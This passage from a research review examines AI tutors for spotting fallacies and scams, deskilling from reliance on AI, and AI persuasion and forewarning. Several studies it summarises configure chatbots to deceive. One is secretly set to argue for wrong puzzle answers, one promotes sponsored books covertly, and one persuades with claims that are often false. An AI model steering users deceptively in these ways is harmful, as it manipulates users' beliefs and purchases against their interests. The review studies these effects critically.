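The table shows that LFTutor teaches roughly as its designers intended. They drew up the list of faults, built a system to avoid them and scored it against the same list. Because the student was simulated, the results don't show whether a person would learn anything.

Shi and colleagues also had 20 people debate with both LFTutor and the ordinary tutor for five to ten rounds each. Participants rated LFTutor significantly better on eight of nine scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 4.15, compared with 3.35 for the ordinary tutor. But Shi and colleagues did not test whether participants could find a fallacy in a new argument, with or without help. The ratings cannot replace such a test, because Soderstrom and Bjork found that learners often prefer the worse method.

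The 20 people also tried a wider range of tactics than the simulated students, contradicted themselves more and sometimes appealed to emotion, for instance by complaining that the tutor didn't care about their opinion. The simulated students gave tidier arguments but kept repeating them. LFTutor's scores with simulated students may therefore not carry over to people.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in their review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. A system's ability to write good rebuttals is not evidence that its users will resist misinformation better in future.

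LFTutor's firmness also carries a risk. Its designers count it as a fault if the tutor changes its position, which makes sense when the text is fallacious. But the texts come from American presidential debates, where people can reasonably disagree about whether an argument is sound. In the test with 20 people, the researchers chose two texts that participants had voted logically valid. If a text were wrongly labelled fallacious, a tutor that never conceded would train people to reject a good argument. Learners who debate only fallacious texts also get no practice in recognising sound ones, so repeated lessons could make them more suspicious of arguments in general without making them better at judging them.

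### Four tools tested on people

In mathematics teaching, researchers have compared AI that guides learners with AI that supplies answers. The following four studies made no such comparison, but they did measure what happened to the people who used the tools:

- Peng, Meng and Ling (2024), in *The media literacy dilemma*, showed people ChatGPT's analysis of the persuasive strategies in health articles.
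- Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, had university students use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" for a semester.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested lessons and a chatbot on people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines.
- Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, had older adults practise on simulated fraud.

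| Study | Comparison group | Time of the last test | What the last test measured | Result of the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | No tool, or a checklist | During use | Credibility of articles, with the analysis on display | Worse than no tool on false articles |
| Zahra and colleagues | None | End of the semester | General critical thinking | No significant change |
| Li and colleagues | Links to government websites | Six months later | Attitudes, and people's own ratings of their vaccine literacy | No significant difference |
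| Deng and colleagues | Reading material only | About one month later | Recognising familiar scam cues in new conversations | No significant difference |

### An analysis that made false articles more believable

Peng and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could support people's judgement by showing them the persuasive strategies in an article. Participants read four short health articles, two true and two false. One of the false claims was that cashews could replace prescription drugs for depression. One group saw an analysis of the persuasive strategies after each article, another had a checklist from the US National Library of Medicine, and a third had no help. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the analyses and the researchers removed its errors, so participants saw more accurate analyses than ChatGPT produced on its own.

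Participants rated how credible each article was, from 1 to 5. People who saw the analyses gave the false articles about 3.2 on average, while people without help gave them about 2.7. The analyses made the false articles more believable but made no significant difference to ratings of the true ones.

The paper also describes the analyses as "equally effective" to the checklist because the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But the checklist did not clearly improve people's judgement either, so matching it is weak evidence that the analyses help.

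Peng and colleagues suggest that people may have distrusted ChatGPT, or resented a machine telling them how to read. A detailed analysis may also have made the articles look worth taking seriously. The participants also could not learn which strategies went with false articles, because they were apparently never told which articles were false. The researchers recommend giving people that information first, then testing them on different articles.

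Analysing style also does little to show whether some of the articles are true. One true article reported that a bite from the lone star tick can make people allergic to red meat. It sounds made up, and only half the people in an earlier pilot study judged it correctly. To recognise it as true, a reader needs facts about ticks, which can't be inferred from the article's style.

The result is too weak to show that such analyses usually do harm. The ChatGPT group had only 31 people left after the researchers excluded 13 who failed a comprehension test on the analysis, and those who remained may have differed from the people in the other groups. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that explaining manipulative techniques always helps.

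In both experiments, people had the AI's help while they judged. Danry and colleagues found a benefit and Peng and colleagues found a loss, possibly because the first AI asked questions and the second gave an analysis. But the tasks also differed. Readers can find a logical flaw in the statement itself, but they need outside knowledge to judge a claim about cashews and depression.

### A semester with a thinking partner

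Zahra and colleagues gave students far more practice. In their spring 2025 undergraduate statistics course, students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, and then reported how their thinking had changed. The instructors set ChatGPT up to respond in a warm, Socratic style and gave marks for how well students used it, regardless of the quality of its output.

The students took the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking before and after the course. The test includes a section on recognising assumptions, which is close to what LFTutor tries to teach. Their average percentile rose from 33 to 37 in that section, stayed at 36 in evaluating arguments, and fell from 44 to 37 in drawing conclusions. None of these changes was statistically significant.

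Over the same months, the students began to rate themselves much more highly on statistics and on most aspects of using AI. Judged by these self-ratings alone, the course would have seemed a success. Their ratings clearly stayed flat on only one aspect of AI literacy, dealing with AI's attempts to persuade them. Those ratings had little room to rise because they started at about 8.5 out of 10.

With 14 students and no comparison group, the pilot could reliably have detected only a large change, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that thinking partners fail. One semester is also a short time to change a general ability, and the Watson-Glaser test covers material far from the students' statistics exercises. The students might have become better at questioning a statistical claim without scoring higher on the test.

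The chat logs provide another explanation. Most of the time, students wanted ChatGPT to confirm or improve an answer. Of their 442 messages, 37% described the assignment, 22% asked for general improvements to their work, and only 12% involved what the researchers classed as higher-order thinking. The mix changed little over the semester, even though the instructors kept reminding students that their own reasoning mattered most.

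A user can get a Socratic tutor to go back to giving answers just by asking it to check the work. LFTutor is designed to prevent this by controlling every reply, but it still led the discussion in fewer than half its dialogues. Outside a classroom, people could also close it and open an ordinary chatbot.

### Five weeks of vaccine lessons

The vaccine trial had the longest follow-up of the four. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong to an AI assistant or to weekly messages with links to government websites. The assistant offered five weekly lessons, each with a chatbot trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through mixed feelings and find their own reasons to change. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions every week.

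Immediately after the five weeks, people who had used the assistant felt readier to get vaccinated, scoring 4.5 out of 10 compared with 3.1 in the other group (d = 0.52). After six months, the scores were 3.6 and 3.4 (d = 0.07). The assistant did not significantly reduce vaccine hesitancy, the trial's main outcome, at any point.

Readiness is an attitude, not a skill. The measure of vaccine literacy comes closer to measuring a skill. People reported how easy it was for them to find, understand and judge information about vaccines and to decide whether to get vaccinated.

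Li and colleagues credit the assistant with a slight, lasting increase in literacy, but scores rose just as much among people who got only links to government web pages. After six months, the assistant's users scored 10.95 out of 16 and the others scored 11.16. The trial therefore provides no evidence that five weeks with the assistant taught people more than the web pages did. Participants also rated their own ability, and were never tested on whether they could tell a true vaccine claim from a false one.

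The researchers suggest top-up sessions, like the boosters in prebunking. These might preserve the change in attitude, but there was no advantage in literacy to preserve.

### Practising on a simulated scammer

Deng and colleagues came closest to testing a skill that people could use alone. Their 144 participants in China were at least 50 years old, and just over half were in their fifties. Everyone first read about common signs of fraud, such as promises of high returns at low risk, or free services as bait. The control group did nothing more. The others then took one of three roles in a chat that looked like the messaging app WeChat:

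- Experiencers talked to an LLM that played a scammer.
- Helpers talked to an LLM that played a potential victim, and tried to persuade it not to fall for the scam.
- Observers read a conversation between a scammer and a victim.

The Helper role makes participants do the judging. The simulated victim retold what the scammer had said and asked for advice. It rejected vague warnings such as "don't trust it", so the participant had to explain what was wrong. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who advised others against telephone sales fraud became less likely to fall for it themselves.

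For the test, participants read a new scam conversation and chose which of six signs of fraud it contained. Each conversation contained three. The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct choices / (signs chosen + signs present)

Someone who chose two of the three right signs and one wrong one would score 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. A perfect answer scores 1.

Helpers and Experiencers did significantly better than the control group, but Observers did not. Helpers may have done well partly because they met more of the material. All three signs of fraud came up in 90% of their conversations, compared with 35% for Experiencers. In 29 of their 66 conversations, Experiencers showed the scammer that they weren't interested, which is the right way to treat a real scammer but ended the lesson early.

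About a month later, 84 people returned and took a test with new conversations and no AI. The groups no longer differed significantly. The average scores of people who had practised stayed about the same, so this doesn't look like the usual decay of a training effect. The control group's score rose, although not significantly, which may be because people learned something from taking the first test or may be chance.

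The follow-up was also too small to rule out a lasting benefit. With only 19 people from the control group, it would probably have missed any advantage smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Helpers were much more likely to return than other participants (78% compared with about half), which makes the groups harder to compare. The safest conclusion is that a few minutes of role-play helped immediately, but nobody knows how much of the benefit lasted.

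Even the immediate gain is limited evidence of resistance to fraud. The control group spent less time on the subject, so the trial cannot show that practising with an AI works better than discussing the same scams with a neighbour. The test also introduced no new kinds of trick, since it used the signs people had already read about, and it measured only recognition, not behaviour.

More importantly, every conversation in the test was a scam. Deng and colleagues left out honest ones because they wanted to measure whether people recognised particular signs, not whether they could sort scams from genuine offers. The F1 score penalises wrong choices only mildly. Someone who ticked all six signs would get 2 × 3 / (6 + 3), which is also 0.67. The trial therefore cannot show whether role-play would make people turn away a real bank employee.

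Researchers can easily mistake a change in suspicion for learning, as another study shows. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 154 people judge whether people or machines had written short news items. They report that participants improved at detecting AI text with practice, because average ratings moved early in the session and then settled. But the ratings moved towards "human-written", so participants were calling more items human, which doesn't show that they got better at telling human and machine text apart.

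A role-play tutor could easily include honest characters, such as a bank employee with a genuine question about a payment, so the learner would have to decide whom to trust.

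## Does reasoning with AI weaken reasoning without it?

Few studies have tested how using AI affects people's unaided judgement of news or scams. More have tested its effect on unaided performance in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. People who let an AI do the work usually do worse alone straight afterwards than people who practised without it. However, the best-controlled estimate of that loss is small, and some AI tutors have raised unaided scores.

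People who rely on a tool can fail to learn a skill, lose a skill they already have, or stop checking the tool's output. A woman who uses a satnav from her first day in a new city may never learn the streets. A taxi driver who knew the city by heart may forget it after years of following directions. A man who knows that a bridge is closed may still drive up to it because he is following the satnav. He still has his skill, so a reminder to check might be enough for him, while the taxi driver would need practice.

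### Fractions after ten minutes with GPT-5

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". The control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

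The other two experiments followed the same plan. The table shows how people did on the three final problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
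| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This rule removed participants who were weak at fractions from the control group, but those in the AI group could copy the assistant's answers and stay in the analysis. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

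In the extreme case, selection could explain the whole gap. As a rough calculation, assume that the AI had no effect and that 74 of every 100 people in each group could solve 74% of the final problems. The control group's average would include only those 74, while the AI group's would also include 23 weak participants. If those 23 solved none of the final problems, the AI group's average would be 74 × 74% / 97, or about 56%, which is almost exactly what Liu and colleagues found.

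The researchers acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the replication. Before the AI appeared, everyone took a short test with three easy problems, and the researchers excluded people for lack of skill only if they failed all three. The two groups' exclusion rates were then almost equal, at 12% and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked examples, that disappeared before the final problems. The gap shrank to six points (d = 0.20) but remained statistically significant.

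The AI group probably didn't lose a skill, since people are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The control group had simply practised more. One of the three final problems had also come up during practice, when the control group had to work it out and the AI group could ask for the answer.

Some people may also have stopped trying. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the difference in skipping was about half the size of the gap in scores in both the replication and the reading experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. But the difference in skipping was not significant in the replication, the largest experiment, so the evidence for lower persistence is weaker than the paper's title implies.

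### Answers and hints

After the replication, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%.

People chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose hints may have been better at fractions or more interested in them, so the results don't show that hints are harmless or that answers do harm.

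Such differences can matter a lot. The people who ignored the AI worked alone, as the control group did, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. Hardly any of them used the AI, so using it cannot explain the gap. If the keener people in the AI group avoided the assistant or asked only for hints, those who asked for answers were probably weaker than the average control participant from the start. The groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems, so it measured ability crudely. Only the comparison between 71% and 77% rests on random assignment.

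### Reading two sides of an argument

Of the three experiments, the reading one is closest to resisting manipulation. Each problem presented two short texts that disagreed, and usually asked how one text's author would respond to the other. In one problem, the first text claimed that bridges would last longer if they were made of concrete that "heals" its own cracks. The second explained that the chemistry seems to depend on seawater. Readers had to recognise that the first text was too optimistic.

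After five such problems with GPT-5, people working alone scored 13 points lower than the control group. A reader who cannot see what one text leaves out will also struggle with a one-sided sales pitch. However, readers in the task were given the counterargument, which a manipulator would hide, and were told there was something to find.

All three experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so they don't show whether the loss would grow with months of use or disappear after a short break.

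### Thinking before asking

In Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people worked on puzzles that required using clues to put six objects in the right order. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes working with or without help, and finally worked alone again. In the groups with help, each click of a button revealed the correct position of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake, and each request slightly reduced the person's bonus.

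All three groups improved with practice. People without access to help correctly placed 1.95 more objects per minute at the end than at the start, compared with 1.66 for people who paid a high price per request and 1.32 for those who paid a low price. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but the low-price group was slower. That group learned less but did not lose any skill it already had. The finding that it learned less is tentative, because the difference between it and the group without help would not pass the usual test of significance.

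People who spent a larger share of their time thinking alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. If two people requested help on every puzzle, one immediately and the other after two minutes of trying, Wu and colleagues would expect the second to learn more. They estimate that one extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final stage.

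That makes "try first, then ask" sensible advice, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers randomly assigned the price of help, not when people asked for it. More determined people may both try for longer and learn faster. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, reduces offloading to LLM assistants. Less offloading gives people more practice, but it doesn't show that they then reason better alone.

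The puzzle experiment also shows that assisted performance is a poor guide to later performance. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final scores from their middle-stage scores, the predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who had not.

### Failing to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of two chatbots in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a plain GPT-4 chatbot that gave answers, and a third with a version that offered hints instead of solutions.

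Bastani and colleagues found that a plain chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. A guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users showed no detectable deficit in the exam. The researchers think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

Because the researchers assigned the tutors at random, this experiment is much better evidence than the comparison between people who chose hints and people who chose answers. It supports guarding a tutor to prevent harm, but it does not show that the guarded tutor taught students more than their textbooks did, even though practice scores more than doubled.

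Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant that was able to write all the code, but this group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. People who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67% (d = 0.74), according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work.

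The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had practised this more, because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. This result is the most relevant to manipulation, since finding the flaw in code that looks right resembles finding the flaw in an argument that sounds right. But the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Those who asked about concepts, or asked the AI to explain the code it wrote, averaged at least 65%. Those who left the coding to the AI averaged less than 40%, as did four people who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their own code. Many people respond to suspicious messages in a similar way, by repeatedly asking an AI "is this right?", and in this study that habit was associated with little learning. But each pattern covers only two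 to seven people, and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

The study also showed that participants in online experiments may use AI even when told not to. In early trials on one recruitment platform, 35% of participants used AI where it was forbidden, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI, so some of their "unassisted" answers may have been produced with its help.

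### When AI helps people learn

Other trials found that people did better alone after using AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people working on mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

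Fan describes two more studies. In a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who kept their gains had mainly asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. Kumar and colleagues had people practise empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them. In that trial of 968 people, skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations, an unusually large effect. A tutor in resisting manipulation would need the same arrangement, in which the learner does the talking and the AI gives feedback.

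Delayed tests can also show worse results for people who used AI. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, with or without an AI. But tutors can withhold too much help. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, those who received direct feedback on their work were about three times as likely to revise it as those who received only prompts to reflect, and combining the two worked best. Beginners who can't yet spot the flaws in an argument may learn nothing from a tutor that only asks them to look for flaws.

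### Losing a skill

To show that AI wears down a skill, researchers have to study people who already have it. The best-known example is colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites the main result of a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

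If AI caused the fall, it harmed patients whose doctors were working without it. But this was an observational study, so the fall may have had other causes. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier or used the AI for the patients in whom they most expected to find something. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have recognised adenomas as well as before but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing them out.

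Other studies of working people are less worrying. Yao describes a call centre where workers who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but their work was more often either poor or good. Perhaps some of them learned from the AI and others let it do their work.

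Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked AI-assisted, for example because they solved more problems at the first attempt, improved slightly less after ChatGPT's release. A one-standard-deviation increase in this pattern was associated with a loss of about 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached contests that ban AI showed no significant loss. These results are only suggestive because Yao inferred AI use from the pattern of practice.

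### Ceasing to check

People can also keep their skill and not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. They tested it on 1,372 people with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs a euro more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of 10.

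Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and argue for the tempting wrong answer on others. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were also about 12 points out of 100 more confident than people without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

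In the first experiment, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, the figure was 73.2%. But people consulted it on only about half the puzzles. Including puzzles they did alone, people in the first experiment accepted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong.

Even these figures overstate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents would have given that answer without the chatbot. The fall in correct answers, from 46% to 32%, is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter of those puzzles.

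In the third experiment, the researchers paid half the participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected wrong AI answers about twice as often as the other participants. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, which suggests they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the chatbot. The table shows discernment (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from the group averages, with rejecting a wrong answer counted as a hit.

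| When people consulted the chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.81 |

People became much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Their general readiness to accept its answers changed little. Evidently they could check answers to some extent but had not been doing so, which is better explained by people ceasing to check than by their losing a skill. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and it did not test whether people stayed alert after both stopped.

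Time pressure had the opposite effect. Across the experiments, people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one themselves about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time when they had 30 seconds per puzzle. Scammers create the same conditions when they insist that a customer must act now.

Being willing to leave a question open also helps people resist manipulation, and AI may weaken that willingness. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy.

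### From puzzles to manipulation

The results on fact-checking apply most directly to this question. Wrong verdicts from fact-checking chatbots have made people trust true headlines less. In a four-week MIT study, people also accepted more fake news after using a chatbot, but the study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

The results on learning are harder to apply to manipulation. Students who get a fraction wrong can see the correct solution, and programmers can see that their code does not run, but someone who believes a false rumour may never find out. Practising alone therefore probably teaches people less about spotting manipulation than about fractions, and they would lose less by handing the task to an AI. They might also gain more from an AI that told them when they were wrong.

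Most adults also have decades of experience with flattery, pressure and excuses, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers were new to their library. A few conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to undo that experience. People who meet an unfamiliar trick, such as a cloned voice on the phone, are more like the programmers. If an AI always deals with the trick for them, they may never learn to recognise it.

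### Is it rational to rely on AI?

A person who uses a calculator loses very little by not practicing long division. Relying on an AI may be just as sensible if it judges claims better than its user does. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

Their own numbers support this. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. The expected accuracy of people with access to it is

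71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This is higher than the 45.8% that people achieved alone whenever p is above 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have raised their average to about 51%. Accepting its answers was reasonable, because participants had no warning that anyone had tampered with it and an ordinary assistant would rarely fail on such puzzles.

Yao points out that losing routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable. Manipulation puts both conditions in doubt, because people often face it when they are not using an AI, and because an average error rate is a poor measure of safety if someone else can choose the errors. If a chatbot were right about everything except which pension to buy, its user could still lose their savings. A manipulator needs only one serious mistake like this, but the formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful.

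Users also cannot easily rely on an assistant to notice manipulation for them. People can see when they need a calculator, but to ask an assistant about a message, they must first suspect that something is wrong with it, and good manipulation gives them no reason to. An assistant that monitored every message and call could notice for them, but they would have to trust it with all of their private conversations.

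Offloading a task to AI is easier to justify for people who already have the skill. Liu and colleagues note that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, however good calculators become. Similarly, someone who has never learned to question a source will find it hard to tell when to check an assistant's verdict. Interviewed for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge it. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to send a stranger money.

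## Can people be prepared in advance for persuasion by an AI?

A few sentences of warning before a political conversation with a chatbot can cut the chatbot's effect on people's opinions by roughly half. The warning seems to work because it tells people that the AI may be trying to persuade them. Only labeling the chatbot as an AI changes little, since most people know that already. But a similar warning did not clearly protect shoppers, and it is not known whether warned people still accept honest persuasion.

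### Why a conversation is harder to resist than a headline

*AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static media, so it is unclear whether the lessons work in conversations that mix help with manipulation. Unlike a headline, a chatbot can answer a reader's objection, or drop an argument that isn't working and try another. And someone who asks it about mortgages may get nine good answers and a tenth that steers them towards one bank.

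*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 19 LLMs discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation changed opinions more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

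The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

An AI that persuades with facts can get many of them wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

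People rarely notice when a persuader's claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). The AI systems in the study changed people's political views by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions.

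The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could look up while chatting. People therefore need a defence that doesn't depend on catching each false claim.

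### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied purchases instead of opinions. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading LLMs.

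Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
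| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to persuade. It then praised the sponsored books and talked down the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Caveats about the alternatives were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. This is hard to spot during the conversation, because a reader who is told that a novel drags in the middle has no reason to think anyone paid for the remark.

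The stakes were low, so the results may not apply to larger decisions, such as choosing a pension. In every group, most people gave up their book when offered a dollar instead, and people the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

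Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each of those products "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% of the group chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than in the unwarned group, where the chatbot's persuasion had raised the share by 34.4 points over neutral descriptions. The warning and labels therefore offset about a sixth of the chatbot's effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of one, so even the largest fall in that range would offset little more than a third of the effect. The researchers also recruited the warned group about two weeks after the unwarned one, which makes the comparison less secure than one within a single experiment.

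### Four sentences before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with forewarning, or telling people before a conversation that the other party may try to persuade them. In four sentences, they warned people that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make unintentional mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

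Researchers tested the warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person had started near the middle. People who had read the warning changed their views 48% less than people who had not (95% interval 37% to 60%).

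The warning reduced movement by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change in absolute terms. Unwarned people moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction is nearer a quarter than a half by this measure. The two fractions differ because the averages behind them weight the topics differently, and unwarned people moved much further on some topics than on others. Some of their movement may not have been persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but it is less exact than the interval makes it look.

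The second experiment also tested a longer warning that revealed which side the AI would take. It worked about as well as the general warning (a reduction of 3.5 points compared with 3.2). A manipulator is unlikely to announce a side, but a school, a bank or an ordinary assistant could give the general warning without the manipulator's cooperation.

### Knowing that it is an AI and knowing what it is for

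Orchinik and Rand based their warning on persuasion knowledge theory, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. Over the years, people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it. That knowledge helps only when people realise that someone is trying to persuade them. If a man's neighbour recommends a boiler, he will probably take the recommendation as friendly advice. If he finds out that the neighbour earns €200 for each new customer, he may wonder what the neighbour left out, although the advice hasn't changed.

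On this account, labeling a message as AI-written should do little to make it less persuasive, because the label doesn't reveal the motive behind the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an argument by GPT-4o for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

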